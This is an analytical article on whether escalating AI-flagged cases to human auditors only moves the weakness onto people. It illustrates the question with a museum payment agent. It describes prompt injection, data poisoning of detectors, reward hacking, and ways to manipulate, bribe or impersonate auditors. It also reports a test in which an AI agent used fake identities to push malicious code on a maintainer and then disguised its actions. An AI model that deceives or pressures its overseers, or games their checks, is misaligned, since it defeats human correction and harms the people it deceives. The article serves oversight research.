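# Human auditors as the weak link when an adversary shapes the cases escalated to them

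## How suspicious cases come to a human auditor

Escalation to a human auditor is a safety arrangement in which an AI system, the detector, screens cases and passes the suspicious ones to a person, the auditor, who releases or blocks each one. The detector may check what goes into another AI system, such as a user's request, or what comes out, such as an answer or a proposed action. Banks handle fraud alerts in much the same way. AI safety has an added difficulty, because the supervised AI system may itself produce the cases that the auditor has to judge.

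Developers escalate suspicious cases to a human auditor because detectors make mistakes, and an adversary can search for those mistakes. A person may be able to settle a case that the detector cannot. But cases designed to deceive are unusually common among those escalated, and people fall for them too. Researchers disagree about whether escalation removes the detector's weakness or only moves it to the auditor.

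### Why AI overseers have exploitable errors

A machine-learning system can perform very well on typical inputs and still fail on inputs that someone chose to make it fail. Adversarial robustness means staying correct on those inputs as well. The first well-known examples of such failures, from 2013, were in image classifiers, which can mislabel a photograph after a change too slight for a person to see.

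In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the AI research nonprofit FAR.AI observed that most plans for making a powerful AI system safe rely on other AI systems. It called the powerful one the main system and the others helpers, which train the main system, check it, or both. If the helpers have exploitable errors and the main system comes to exploit those errors, the plan fails, however well the helpers do on ordinary inputs.

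The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. People rate a sample of the main system's outputs, and a reward model learns to predict those ratings. The main system then trains against the predictions, because asking a person every time would be slow and expensive. Training moves the main system towards outputs that score well, whether they are good or the reward model has overrated them. FAR.AI noted that reward models for language have given high scores to gibberish, which is one reason developers penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point.

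The severity of this problem depends on whether the main system can exploit the helper and how much incentive it has to do so. FAR.AI rated several approaches on these two factors, and described the ratings as subjective. It rated the risk as high when the helper supplies the training signal, as a reward model does, and low to medium when the helper only inspects or tests the main system, because the main system doesn't learn directly from inspection. But a laboratory that has spent heavily on a system is unlikely to discard it after one failed check. It will probably adjust the training and try again, and each new attempt is another chance for the system to pass the check with the fault still present.

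FAR.AI argued that AI systems do not become robust simply by becoming more capable. Its main evidence came from KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, and the opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. Go was a hard test for the attackers because Go programs are built to withstand opponents. But playing Go is very different from judging text or payments, and FAR.AI conceded that the result might not carry over. It gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transformed the world economy, 45% that they would do so afterwards, and 35% that they never would.

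In 2023 FAR.AI wrote that it knew of no machine-learning system doing non-trivial work that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Its more recent results are mixed. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), it ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", a reusable trick that gets harmful help on more than three quarters of the requests in a field such as biology or hacking. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacks found nothing against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding a jailbreak by this method, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000.

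So the best-defended models are no longer easy to break. But the estimate assumes a low-effort attacker, and for some models expert knowledge multiplied the number of working jailbreaks about tenfold. The test also concerned requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and a model that reliably refuses them may be less reliable at judging another AI's work.

FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* had already considered human correction as a remedy. If the helper keeps learning while the main system trains, people can spot an exploit and correct the helper's scores. The paper called this relatively easy, provided the exploit doesn't fool the people and their corrections arrive in time. Escalating cases to a human auditor depends on the same two conditions.

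### From flag to verdict

Suppose a museum uses an AI agent to arrange the loan of a sculpture from abroad. The agent can read web pages, send email and make payments within a budget. It requests a transfer of $18,400, as a deposit against customs duty, to a freight company the museum has never dealt with.

The detector scores the request before any money moves. It might use the amount, the payee and the pages the agent has just read, and return 0.83 on a scale from 0 (ordinary) to 1 (almost certainly an attack). Working systems check different things. According to OpenAI's *o3 cua system card*, Operator, the company's agent for using websites, has a monitor that reads the current screenshot and pauses the agent if something looks suspicious. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a classifier checks each action and is meant to stop any that are irreversible, destructive or directed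 outside the user's own environment, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A threshold then determines whether the score is high enough to flag. If the museum has set its threshold at 0.7, the freight deposit goes to a person. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also give the reviewer more honest payments to read. A threshold can also apply to a count of blocked actions. Anthropic's classifier blocks risky actions without consulting anyone, and the agent usually finds another way to proceed or asks the user. The software falls back to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so by the time the user takes over, the agent has repeatedly tried actions that the classifier judged unsafe.

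Escalation differs from asking a person to approve everything, because an auditor who receives only flagged cases sees a much more unusual sample. OpenAI's agent also asks for confirmation before it finalises a transaction, whether or not the monitor has found anything wrong, so the person confirming sees mostly honest purchases.

Next, the auditor reviews material about the case. In the museum, the auditor might be the registrar, who handles loans, and the screen might show the amount, the payee, the detector's score and a paragraph in which the agent explains the deposit. It will seldom show everything, because the agent may have read forty pages before making its request. Who wrote each piece matters a good deal. The explanation comes from the system under suspicion, a quotation from the freight company's website may come from a thief, and either can be used to mislead the registrar.

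The registrar releases the payment or blocks it. A wrong release may lose the money for good, since bank transfers are hard to recall, whereas a wrong block leaves a sculpture in a warehouse for a few days. Some procedures allow a third option, such as asking for more documents or a second opinion, which delays the decision.

The verdict may then become training data. If the museum's supplier retrains the detector on past decisions, a correct verdict makes it better at judging similar cases, but a wrong release makes it give similar requests lower scores, so they fall below the threshold and go through without any person seeing them. Security researchers call it data poisoning when someone corrupts the training data deliberately, and FAR.AI listed it as a risk for any system that keeps learning while in use. The developer might also use the verdicts to train the agent, which would then learn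 what gets past the registrar.

### Rare, unfamiliar or built to mislead

The freight deposit could be hard to judge because it is rare. The museum may borrow from abroad once in five years, so the registrar has no memory of what a normal deposit looks like. It could also be hard because the registrar would need a specialist to say whether customs officials want a deposit of that size for a bronze on temporary loan. Or somebody could have built it to mislead, choosing the amount, the wording and the timing so that a careful registrar would approve it.

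Practising on rare cases helps the registrar handle them, and an expert can supply missing knowledge. Both remedies work because customs rules do not change in response to the registrar's efforts. But an attacker adapts, for example by registering a company once the registrar starts looking up payees in the company register. An attacker also has good reason to use rare and technical matters as cover, so misleading cases are often rare and technical too. Researchers' disagreement over human auditors is about the cases built to mislead, and cases that are merely difficult serve mainly as a comparison.

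An attack is a case that someone built, or an optimising process selected, to get a wrong decision from the detector or the auditor. Adversarial selection means that the cases reaching the auditor are those most likely to mislead, because someone or something chose them for that. An attacker may do this deliberately, by trying many versions of a request and keeping the one that works, but it can also happen without anyone intending it.

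### Who or what does the misleading

The most familiar adversary is an outside person. A thief could put text on the freight company's website that instructs any AI agent reading the page to pay a deposit at once. OpenAI's screenshot monitor is designed to catch this technique, called prompt injection. The thief's text has to persuade the agent first and then, if the detector flags the payment, the registrar.

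The adversary may also be the AI system itself. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) defines a misaligned AI system as one that acts autonomously in pursuit of a goal contrary to that of its developers or users. An incident in July 2026 came close to this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing several models on a hacking exercise. The models had internet access, and some safety filters were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

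The maintainer saw that code in ordinary review, not because a detector had escalated it. It is also unclear what the agent thought it was doing, because AISI could not establish when it believed it was in a test. The agent was pursuing the task AISI had set, but by means AISI had not sanctioned. A hard task and a human reviewer in the way were enough to lead it to attack the reviewer, with no sign of a long-term plan. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

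A training process can act as the adversary without any intent to deceive. FAR.AI observed that the "adversary" may simply be stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's internal numbers step by step to improve its score. It cited a system trained on human ratings that learned to look as if it was grasping an object without actually grasping it, because the raters rewarded what looked right to them. The same could happen with the museum's agent. If requests that mention customs bonds in a confident tone win approval more often, then training on approvals will produce more confident talk of customs bonds, whether or not the payments are sound. For the registrar, the result is much the same as facing a skilled liar.

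### Kinds of manipulation

Manipulation is influence through false beliefs, biases, threats or bribes rather than sound reasons. Dassanayake and colleagues divide it into changing incentives, persuasion and deception, and note that real attempts often combine them.

An adversary can use a bribe or blackmail to change the registrar's incentives, so that the wrong decision is in the registrar's interest. The registrar may then release a payment despite knowing it is improper.

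Persuasion uses argument and rhetoric to change what a person believes or values. It may offer reasons that are valid, at least on the surface, or play on emotions, social pressure and habits of thought. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that the Mythos 5 agent wrote to the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". Auditors cannot protect themselves by ignoring every argument, because honest cases come with arguments too. The registrar, for example, needs a sound explanation of the customs deposit.

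Deception creates a false belief that leads to the decision the adversary wants. It can be explicit, as with a forged customs notice, or work by omission, as when the agent's summary doesn't mention that the freight company's website went up last week. Omission works especially well in escalation because the auditor already sees only part of the case.

### Catch rate, false alarm rate and prevalence

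The detector and the auditor each have a catch rate, which is the share of attacks it flags or blocks, and a false alarm rate, which is the share of ordinary cases it flags or blocks. An attack on the museum succeeds if the detector misses it or the registrar releases it.

Both rates depend on the cases used to measure them. For Claude Code's classifier, *Measuring the Permission Gate* cites early figures from Anthropic of 0.4% false alarms and 17% misses (a catch rate of 83%) on real traffic. It also reports a much higher miss rate in its own test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's intention was clear but the proper scope of the action was not. Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, write attacks designed to find the classifier's weak points. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, misses on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic warned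 against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. Similarly, an auditor's catch rate on clumsy frauds is a poor guide to the catch rate on frauds that someone has refined against auditors.

Prevalence is the share of attacks in a given set of cases, so it depends on which cases are counted. Attacks may be extremely rare among all the payments that the museum's agent requests in a year. They are more common among the flagged payments that the registrar reviews, because a useful detector is more likely to flag an attack than an ordinary payment, but most of the flagged payments may still be legitimate.

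## The view that escalation only moves the problem onto people

If an adversary can search for a detector's mistakes, it can presumably search for an auditor's mistakes too. In its simplest form, the argument that escalation only relocates the weakness has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The detector escalates whatever looks most like an attack, so attacks make up a larger share of the auditor's cases than of the detector's.
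2. Human judgement, like a machine classifier, fails on some inputs, and an adversary can find those inputs.
3. Escalation does nothing to make the auditor harder to mislead.
4. So escalation moves the weakness from the detector to the auditor.

### Which attacks reach the auditor

The first premise is true of any useful detector. Suppose a company runs agents for hundreds of museums, and 10 of the agents' 100,000 payment requests are attacks. A detector that flags 8 of the attacks and 1% of the honest requests will send the auditors about 1,008 cases. Attacks are then about eighty times more common among the escalated requests than among all requests (0.8% versus 0.01%), though more than 99% of the escalated requests are still honest.

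However, auditors see only the attacks that the detector noticed. If an attack was refined only against the detector and gets past it, no person sees it. If the detector catches it, an auditor may find it easy to reject, because nobody designed it to persuade a person. Escalated attacks are especially misleading to auditors only when someone or something has prepared them for a human reader. It is unclear how often that happens, since developers seldom publish what share of their escalated cases turn out to be attacks.

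### Wei Dai's analogy

Wei Dai put forward a broad version of the second premise in two December 2018 posts, now in the *Human-AI Safety* collection on the discussion forum LessWrong. Machine classifiers make errors on deliberately altered inputs, called adversarial examples, and on situations unlike those in their training. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. People formed their values in a limited range of circumstances, and outside that range those values might give essentially random answers. Even an AI system that sincerely tried to help people work out what they want could come up with moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

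Dai also expected manipulating people to be easier than protecting them from manipulation. A manipulative system can check whether its target has accepted an idea and learn from the result, but a protective system has no such simple test, because manipulation and useful information can look alike.

One commenter, an AI safety researcher, thought the analogy between people and image classifiers was weaker than it seems. The commenter argued that people have explicit reasoning as well as quick intuition, and should be able to use it to notice when something is wrong. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in conditions very different from those humans evolved in, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they trained on. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree, but replied that both can be wrong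 in the same direction, or one can be confident enough to override the other. Dai thought this check often works against human manipulators, with cults and conspiracy theories as possible exceptions, but doubted that it would hold up against a much more powerful search for weaknesses.

Another commenter asked what the analogy added, since everyone already agreed that people behave badly on some inputs. Dai answered that it had made those inputs seem more common. Dai had thought of human errors as being like software bugs that appear in rare cases, but now thought that people might behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations and badly all around it. An attacker may never find a case that misleads an auditor if such cases are rare and scattered, but will need only a modest search if there is one close to every ordinary case.

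Another objection was that a person's values cannot be mistaken, because there is nothing else to measure them against. This is a problem for Dai's claim about values, but much less of a problem for a claim about auditors. Whether the freight company ships sculptures is a matter of fact, so the registrar's verdict can be wrong.

### Images that mislead both machines and people

Dai argued from analogy and offered no experiments. Researchers have since tested the idea most directly on images. A program makes an adversarial image by repeatedly adjusting a photograph's pixels so that a classifier favors a wrong label, within a limit that keeps the photograph looking almost the same. People usually still label the image correctly. In *Representation of White- and Black-Box Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a brain-imaging study, participants correctly sorted 97.5% of clean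 images, and 97.7% and 96.6% of images altered by two standard attacks.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) looked for an influence too weak to change what people say they see. In their first experiment, 38 people saw each image briefly. Their error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher on the altered images than on control images, which had the same alteration turned upside down.

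Three larger experiments, with just under 400 people each, had no time limit. In one, participants saw two versions of the same picture and had to choose which looked more like a cat, for example. The picture showed neither a cat nor a truck, but the researchers had altered it so that classifiers labelled one version a cat and the other a truck. According to Google DeepMind (2024), where several of the researchers worked, participants typically felt their choice was arbitrary. Yet in all three experiments, their choices agreed with the classifiers' roughly 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance. With the smallest alteration, two brightness levels out of 255, people chose the predicted picture on 52% of trials, while a neural network that had not been used to make the pictures chose it on 85.3%.

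The effect on people is real but small, and it appeared only when they had no other grounds for choosing. An auditor normally has such grounds. When the researchers asked what a picture showed, people made few mistakes even with the largest alterations. But as Veerabadran and colleagues pointed out, a weak effect on each person can be reliable across a population, and software can produce such images in very large numbers.

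Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a much larger effect by changing the classifier that guided the alterations. Alterations guided by an ordinary classifier hardly affected people, so the researchers also tested classifiers trained partly on adversarial images, a standard way of making them more robust. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. At the largest alteration in the main tests, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original picture. When the researchers tried to make people see a particular animal, participants chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Fooling people still took alterations about twice as strong as fooling comparable classifiers did.

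Some of these answers may not have been mistakes. The alterations were much smaller than the usual difference between two photographs, but people could recognise features of the new animal in them, and someone who reports a dog after the program has drawn in parts of one is not obviously wrong. The result is also awkward for escalation, because if making a detector more robust makes its remaining errors more like human ones, an attack that deceives the improved detector is more likely to deceive the auditor too. So far the evidence for this comes only from images.

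*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović and colleagues, 2020) found that people and machines agreed only weakly on an earlier set of adversarial images, and that agreement varied widely between participants. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on colour and on the few answers available, and it fell to near chance when the researchers controlled for such factors. The later experiments answer part of this criticism. Veerabadran and colleagues, for instance, asked two different questions about the same pair of pictures and got different answers, so people were not just picking the odder-looking picture. But the size of the effect clearly depends on how researchers choose the images and phrase the question.

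### From images to decisions and arguments

In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of Veerabadran's co-authors, described targeted manipulation of people as one of his largest fears about AI. Drawing on their work, he suggested that the human brain may be open to some of the strong manipulations that work on neural networks.

The experiments support only part of this view. Veerabadran and colleagues attributed the agreement between people and machines to a shared sensitivity to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. A written argument is different because the registrar can reread it, check its claims and think about it for a day, and is less likely to overlook a changed word than a slight change in brightness. The image results show that an adversary can find inputs that push people towards a particular error, but they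 provide very little evidence about how often an argument would do so.

An experiment on simple decisions, *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020), comes somewhat closer. People chose repeatedly between two squares on a screen, each of which might give a reward. Before each choice, an AI adversary decided which squares would give one, with the aim of making people prefer a target square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't make the target more rewarding overall. The 157 participants still chose the target 70% of the time. The adversary placed the target's rewards in rounds when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to see them.

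The adversary told no lies and affected people only through the timing of what they saw. An agent that controls which documents reach the registrar, and in what order, could use the same method. But the participants were playing a game with smiley faces as rewards and, unlike the registrar, had no way to investigate what they were shown.

Direct evidence about language is more recent. In a trial with 233 participants, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) found that AI agents with hidden aims could shift people's choices. *When AI Persuades* (2026) reported no earlier research on whether an adversary could mislead people only through how an AI's explanation is framed.

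The kind of error matters as well as its frequency. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), by researchers at AISI, distinguishes random noise in human judgement from systematic error. If auditors err at random, taking the majority view of several will remove most of the noise. But if a case pushes them all in the same direction, a second and third auditor will mostly repeat the first one's mistake. Adversarial images seem to cause some shared error, since Veerabadran and colleagues found pictures that affected separate groups of participants in the same way.

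Systematic error can also do damage without an attacker. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan to have AI agents do more and more of AI safety research. They argue that much of this research consists of tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so the agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if none of them tried to sabotage the work.

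### A threat model of human oversight

Instead of misleading the auditor, an attacker might only need to steal the auditor's password. Computer security specialists use threat modelling to list the ways someone could attack a system. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Ditz and Lazar, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, and their colleagues apply this method to the people who oversee AI. They argue that human oversight creates a "new attack surface", meaning additional points at which an attacker can try to get in or do harm.

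They began with a data-flow diagram, which shows the parts of a system and what passes between them. Its six parts are the users, the AI system, the oversight personnel, the software that supports the personnel, their managers, and an external advisory board. The AI system sends operating data to the personnel, who can reply with a correction or a shutdown command. The personnel pass the data to their software, which helps them decide how to respond. Managers send the personnel instructions and receive reports from them, the advisory board gives them guidelines, and users can report problems to them directly. Apart from the exchanges between users and the AI system, every flow in the diagram starts or ends with the personnel.

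The diagram also marks five trust boundaries between parts with different rights, including the right to intervene. Four of them separate the personnel from the users, the AI system, the managers and the advisory board. The fifth separates the users from the AI system. In the museum, the agent's explanation of the customs deposit crosses such a boundary, because the agent can only request a payment, while the registrar can release it.

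Ditz and colleagues took four requirements of effective oversight from earlier research and asked how an attacker could defeat each one. They used STRIDE, a standard checklist that covers false identities, tampering, untraceable actions, leaks, blocked access and unauthorised gains in privilege.

| Requirement | What the overseer needs | How an attack can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the AI system and of what an intervention would do | Hidden instructions or corrupted training data change the system's behaviour, and altered logs conceal the change |
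| Causal power | The ability to stop or correct the system | An attacker cuts the overseer's connection, or the system gains enough privileges to override commands |
| Self-control | Command of one's own actions | Someone threatens the overseer, or uses stolen credentials to act in the overseer's name |
| Fitting intentions | The motivation to do the job properly | Someone bribes the overseer, or a hostile person gets hired for the role |

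The attacker in this model may be the AI system itself. An agent with access to the right tools might find an overseer's credentials and use them to approve its own actions. The four requirements can also fail without an attack. For example, fatigue weakens self-control, and poor working conditions can reduce motivation.

Ditz and colleagues based their list on reasoning about an abstract system, so it contains no estimate of how often these attacks happen or succeed. They left organisations to rank the threats by ease and likely damage, and proposed countermeasures such as encryption and staff training. Many of the attacks, such as logging in under the auditor's name, would work even if the auditor had perfect judgement. The model is good evidence that adding an auditor gives attackers more targets, but it doesn't show that auditors are easy to mislead.

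### What an auditor has that a detector lacks

The third premise, that escalation does not make the auditor harder to mislead, is true in a narrow sense. Developers can retrain a detector on thousands of attacks that once got past it, but they have no equivalent way to train a human auditor. However, auditors work under different conditions from detectors, some of which make attacks harder.

An attacker can't query a person nearly as often as a model. An attacker who stole a copy of the detector could test thousands of versions of a request before sending one. Gaziv and colleagues noted that nobody has the full access to the human visual system's inner workings that researchers use to attack classifiers. Dezfouli and colleagues considered it unfeasible to train their adversary directly on people, who respond too slowly to provide enough training data.

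They got around this protection by fitting a neural network to the past choices of 484 people and training the adversary against it. The adversary got the network to choose the target square 76.4% of the time and real people 70%, so most of its effect carried over. An attacker may not need data from many people. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) reports that a small set of one person's answers was enough to design images that steered that person's choices more precisely. An attacker could use an auditor's past verdicts in the same way, and Ditz and colleagues say organisations should keep information such as interventions and decision protocols confidential.

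An auditor can also draw on information from outside the case. The registrar can phone the lender and ask who is shipping the sculpture, so a thief who has forged every document on the screen would also have to deceive the lender. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) made a similar point about hospitals in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. If a hacker replaced a patient's scan with a completely different one, the radiologist could notice that it didn't fit the patient's history and earlier scans.

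Zhou and colleagues then tested a subtler attack, using software to add signs of cancer to mammograms or remove them. The altered images misled a diagnostic AI system in 69.1% of the cases it had originally got right. Five specialist radiologists, working only from the images, identified between 29% and 71% of the altered ones. They might have done better with the patients' records. The range suggests how much harder it is for an auditor to spot tampering when the screen shows only material an attacker could have changed.

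A third difference is that people and detectors tend to make different mistakes. The philosopher David Danks wrote in IEEE Spectrum that human performance is "strongly robust to adversarial attacks against AIs", and for that reason recommended keeping people involved in operating military AI systems. One image classifier mistook a turtle for a rifle, an error no intelligence officer would make. Zhou and Firestone, in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), found that people can often predict which wrong label a machine will give an adversarial image, which suggests that they could help recognise such attacks.

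But Danks was describing attacks on AI systems, and an attacker who expects an auditor will prepare for one. He also saw that his recommendation was limited, because surveillance systems process far more data than people can look at. An attack on the AI system can therefore distort the information people use to make decisions. The registrar who reads only the agent's summary faces the same risk.

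Under escalation, an attacker doesn't have to fool both the detector and the auditor, because an attack that fools the detector completely never reaches the auditor. The attacker would have to fool both only if both checked every case. The auditor's different way of judging helps only with attacks that the detector flags as suspicious, so the museum benefits more from it when it sets a low threshold for escalation.

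An auditor can also refuse to decide. Zhou and colleagues let their radiologists answer "unsure", and a radiologist who suspects a fake won't base a diagnosis on it. The registrar can hold the deposit until the lender calls back. The extra time may also help. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* (2020) notes that people have made errors under time limits on adversarial images even when they can clearly see the right label. Refusing works well when a delay does little harm and nothing happens without approval, but badly when the system must act within seconds or managers treat every unanswered case as a failure.

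### Three meanings of "moved"

Saying that the weakness has "moved" could mean that it is as large as before, smaller but still real, or different in kind. The evidence for these three claims is very different.

Escalation leaves the weakness as large as before only if auditors are about as easy to mislead as detectors. The image experiments mostly count against this, since tiny alterations that swayed a neural network on 85.3% of trials barely moved people from chance. The mammogram results are less reassuring, because the least successful radiologist missed 71% of the altered images, close to the 69.1% that misled the AI system. Spotting a fake and making a diagnosis are different tasks, however. Experts may have little advantage when an attacker has changed the details they rely on.

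A smaller weakness can still make escalation a bad choice, depending on the alternative. Suppose the museum could block every flagged payment automatically. To avoid holding up too many honest payments, it would need a high threshold, at which the detector catches perhaps 70% of attacks. With a registrar to release the honest payments, it could lower the threshold and flag 95% of attacks. If the registrar blocks 80% of those flagged attacks, the museum stops 76% overall and is slightly better off. If the registrar blocks only 70%, the museum stops about 67% and would have been safer without a human check. In this example, the registrar must block about 74% of flagged attacks for escalation to break even, even when someone has designed those attacks to get past the registrar.

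The best-supported claim is that auditors' weakness differs in kind from that of detectors, which can be true even if auditors are much harder to mislead. Unlike a classifier, a registrar can be bribed or have their family threatened, but an adversary cannot copy the registrar and practise on the copy overnight, although a model of the registrar's past decisions may come close. Tests of auditors' judgement leave part of the risk unmeasured, because a registrar who never believed a forged customs notice could still release the deposit under threat.

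## The view that auditors are safe if they are shown little enough

A case can mislead an auditor only through what the auditor sees of it. In a series of posts that began in 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a defence based on this, in which every case is cut into pieces too small to carry an attack and nobody sees more than one piece at a time. He called the aim security amplification, which means making a group of judges harder to attack than any single member.

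In Christiano's scheme for training AI systems, iterated distillation and amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of AI assistants that imitate the person. Developers then train a new system to give the same answers faster, and it becomes the assistant in the next round. An input that corrupts the person would also corrupt a good imitation, so a single human weakness could spread through the whole system. Escalation has a smaller version of this problem when an auditor's verdicts become training data.

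### Random lapses and attacks

Even a well-meaning judge has random lapses. Christiano imagined that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A group can guard against such lapses through a process he called reliability amplification. Three copies of the judge discuss a decision, and each proposes an action and votes for every proposal it approves of. The group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of lapsing, two or more will lapse together only about 0.03% of the time.

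When one copy lapses, the other two still have to recognise its proposal as bad. They also need to be about as capable as the faulty copy, because a much more capable one could persuade them to accept the proposal. If a question has many good answers, the sound copies must also be able to agree on one.

Christiano uses "attack" to mean an input that makes the judge go wrong consistently. If an argument persuades one copy of the judge to sabotage the group, it will persuade ten copies too, so a vote among them is worthless. Human auditors are not copies of each other, but a second opinion doesn't protect against an attack on a weakness they share.

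### The complexity argument

Suppose that every question has some complexity, k. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack that works on one person, and let k_0 be the complexity of the basic questions that the group answers directly because it cannot split them any further. Christiano hoped that

k_0 < k_A

If this holds, and the group can split every question above k_0 into strictly simpler ones, it can keep splitting until all the pieces are below k_A, so nobody sees an attack. An attacker would need a more complex case that still causes trouble after the group has split it. Christiano hoped to repeat the process, building groups out of groups, until no attack of feasible complexity was left.

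The argument needs a measure of complexity, and Christiano suggested

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

Here µ(Q) is the probability that a person who had to come up with a question at random, by any method not meant to do harm, would come up with Q. If the logarithm is to base 2, complexity is in bits, and each extra bit halves the probability. A question that would come up once in 1,000 tries has a complexity of about 10 bits, and one that would come up once in a billion has about 30. The measure depends on how much searching it takes to find a question, not on the question's length. A commonplace sentence can be less complex than a short string of nonsense, and a confidence trick tailored to one museum's registrar is very complex.

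Splitting lowers complexity because the same small questions arise in many larger ones. In Christiano's definition, half of the random questions come from picking a larger question and then one of the sub-questions that arise in answering it. Suppose that 1,000 different payment cases each have a probability of one in a billion and 16 sub-questions, one of which is "Is this company over a year old?" The probability of that sub-question is then at least 1,000 × (1/1,000,000,000) × (1/32), or about one in 32 million. The 32 is 16 doubled, because only half of the random questions arise this way. The sub-question's complexity is therefore at most 25 bits, compared with 30 for each case.

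This works only if the sub-question leaves out enough detail. With 16 sub-questions per case, someone who sees one of them should have no better than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing which case it came from. The question "Is $18,400 a normal customs deposit for a bronze on loan?" is far too specific, because it practically identifies the museum's case.

Christiano wrote of the formula that "there's no way that this is the right definition", and he expected to find a better one.

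### How little is little enough

Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million (10^8) queries contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10^30. He didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear. In bits, the two figures are about 27 and 100. Both are intuitions about a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who has heard about every known danger, and someone without that background, such as a museum registrar, might be easier to attack.

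The lower figure, 100 million queries, is small enough for people to test, but 10^30 is not. Christiano calculated that a person who produces a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 in a year. At that rate, 100 million queries would take 500 person-years. But he suspected that people who were looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, which would reduce the work to between six person-months and 50 person-years.

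Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, converted these figures into amounts of text and image:

| What a person sees | About 10^8 possibilities (probably safe) | About 10^30 possibilities (probably unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any combination of words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any string of lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
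| A greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

A limit on what an auditor is shown allows more words of ordinary English than of arbitrary word combinations, because much of English is predictable. Even so, the amount Christiano felt safe with is shorter than most sentences in a business email.

Saunders used the figures to distinguish two conceptions of the human overseer that readers of Christiano's posts had been confusing. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and can read as much of the case as that time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can handle only inputs from a finite set, whether the input is the original question or an answer from someone else. Overseers have to pass anything larger to one another unread.

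Christiano called the method for doing this meta-execution. An overseer might receive the question "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?", where the brackets stand for messages that the overseer can forward but not open. As an example, he imagined a person who fails badly when they read the words "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, one overseer sees only the word "playing", another sees only that some assertion denies some property of some person, and nobody reads the whole phrase. An attacker would have to get the overseers to write the phrase themselves while working, and the overseers can make this difficult by varying their wording at random.

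A wrong but compelling argument is harder to handle, because somebody has to evaluate it. Christiano expected many such arguments to stop being convincing once people judged an outline of the steps instead of the full text. He conceded that an argument might remain convincing as an outline, as an outline of that outline, and so on, but he had trouble thinking of a plausible example and wasn't sure that such an argument should be called misleading. He later added a note that meta-execution cannot work on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible.

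### The freight deposit under both designs

Suppose the request for the museum's $18,400 deposit is fraudulent. The file contains the loan agreement, the agent's explanation, pages from the freight company's website, a forged customs notice and an email that seems to come from the lender's director. The sender pleads with the museum to pay by five o'clock and warns that the sculpture will otherwise miss the exhibition's opening.

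As a high-bandwidth overseer, the registrar spends an hour with the whole file. She may notice that the customs notice and the freight company give the same telephone number. She may also remember that the director's earlier letters were dry and formal, or see that the loan agreement makes the lender pay for transport, so the museum shouldn't owe a deposit. But she also reads the plea, which the thief wrote for someone in her position. With the opening three days away, she may decide that the telephone number is a clerical error.

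In the low-bandwidth design, software sends pieces of about ten words to many different people. One sees "Registered 3 March. Today is 20 May. Under a year?" and answers yes. Another gets "Does [x] name the payee in [y]?" and forwards both messages. A third receives the plea as "please pay by five o'clock today" and records it as a deadline, and nobody feels hurried or sorry for the director.

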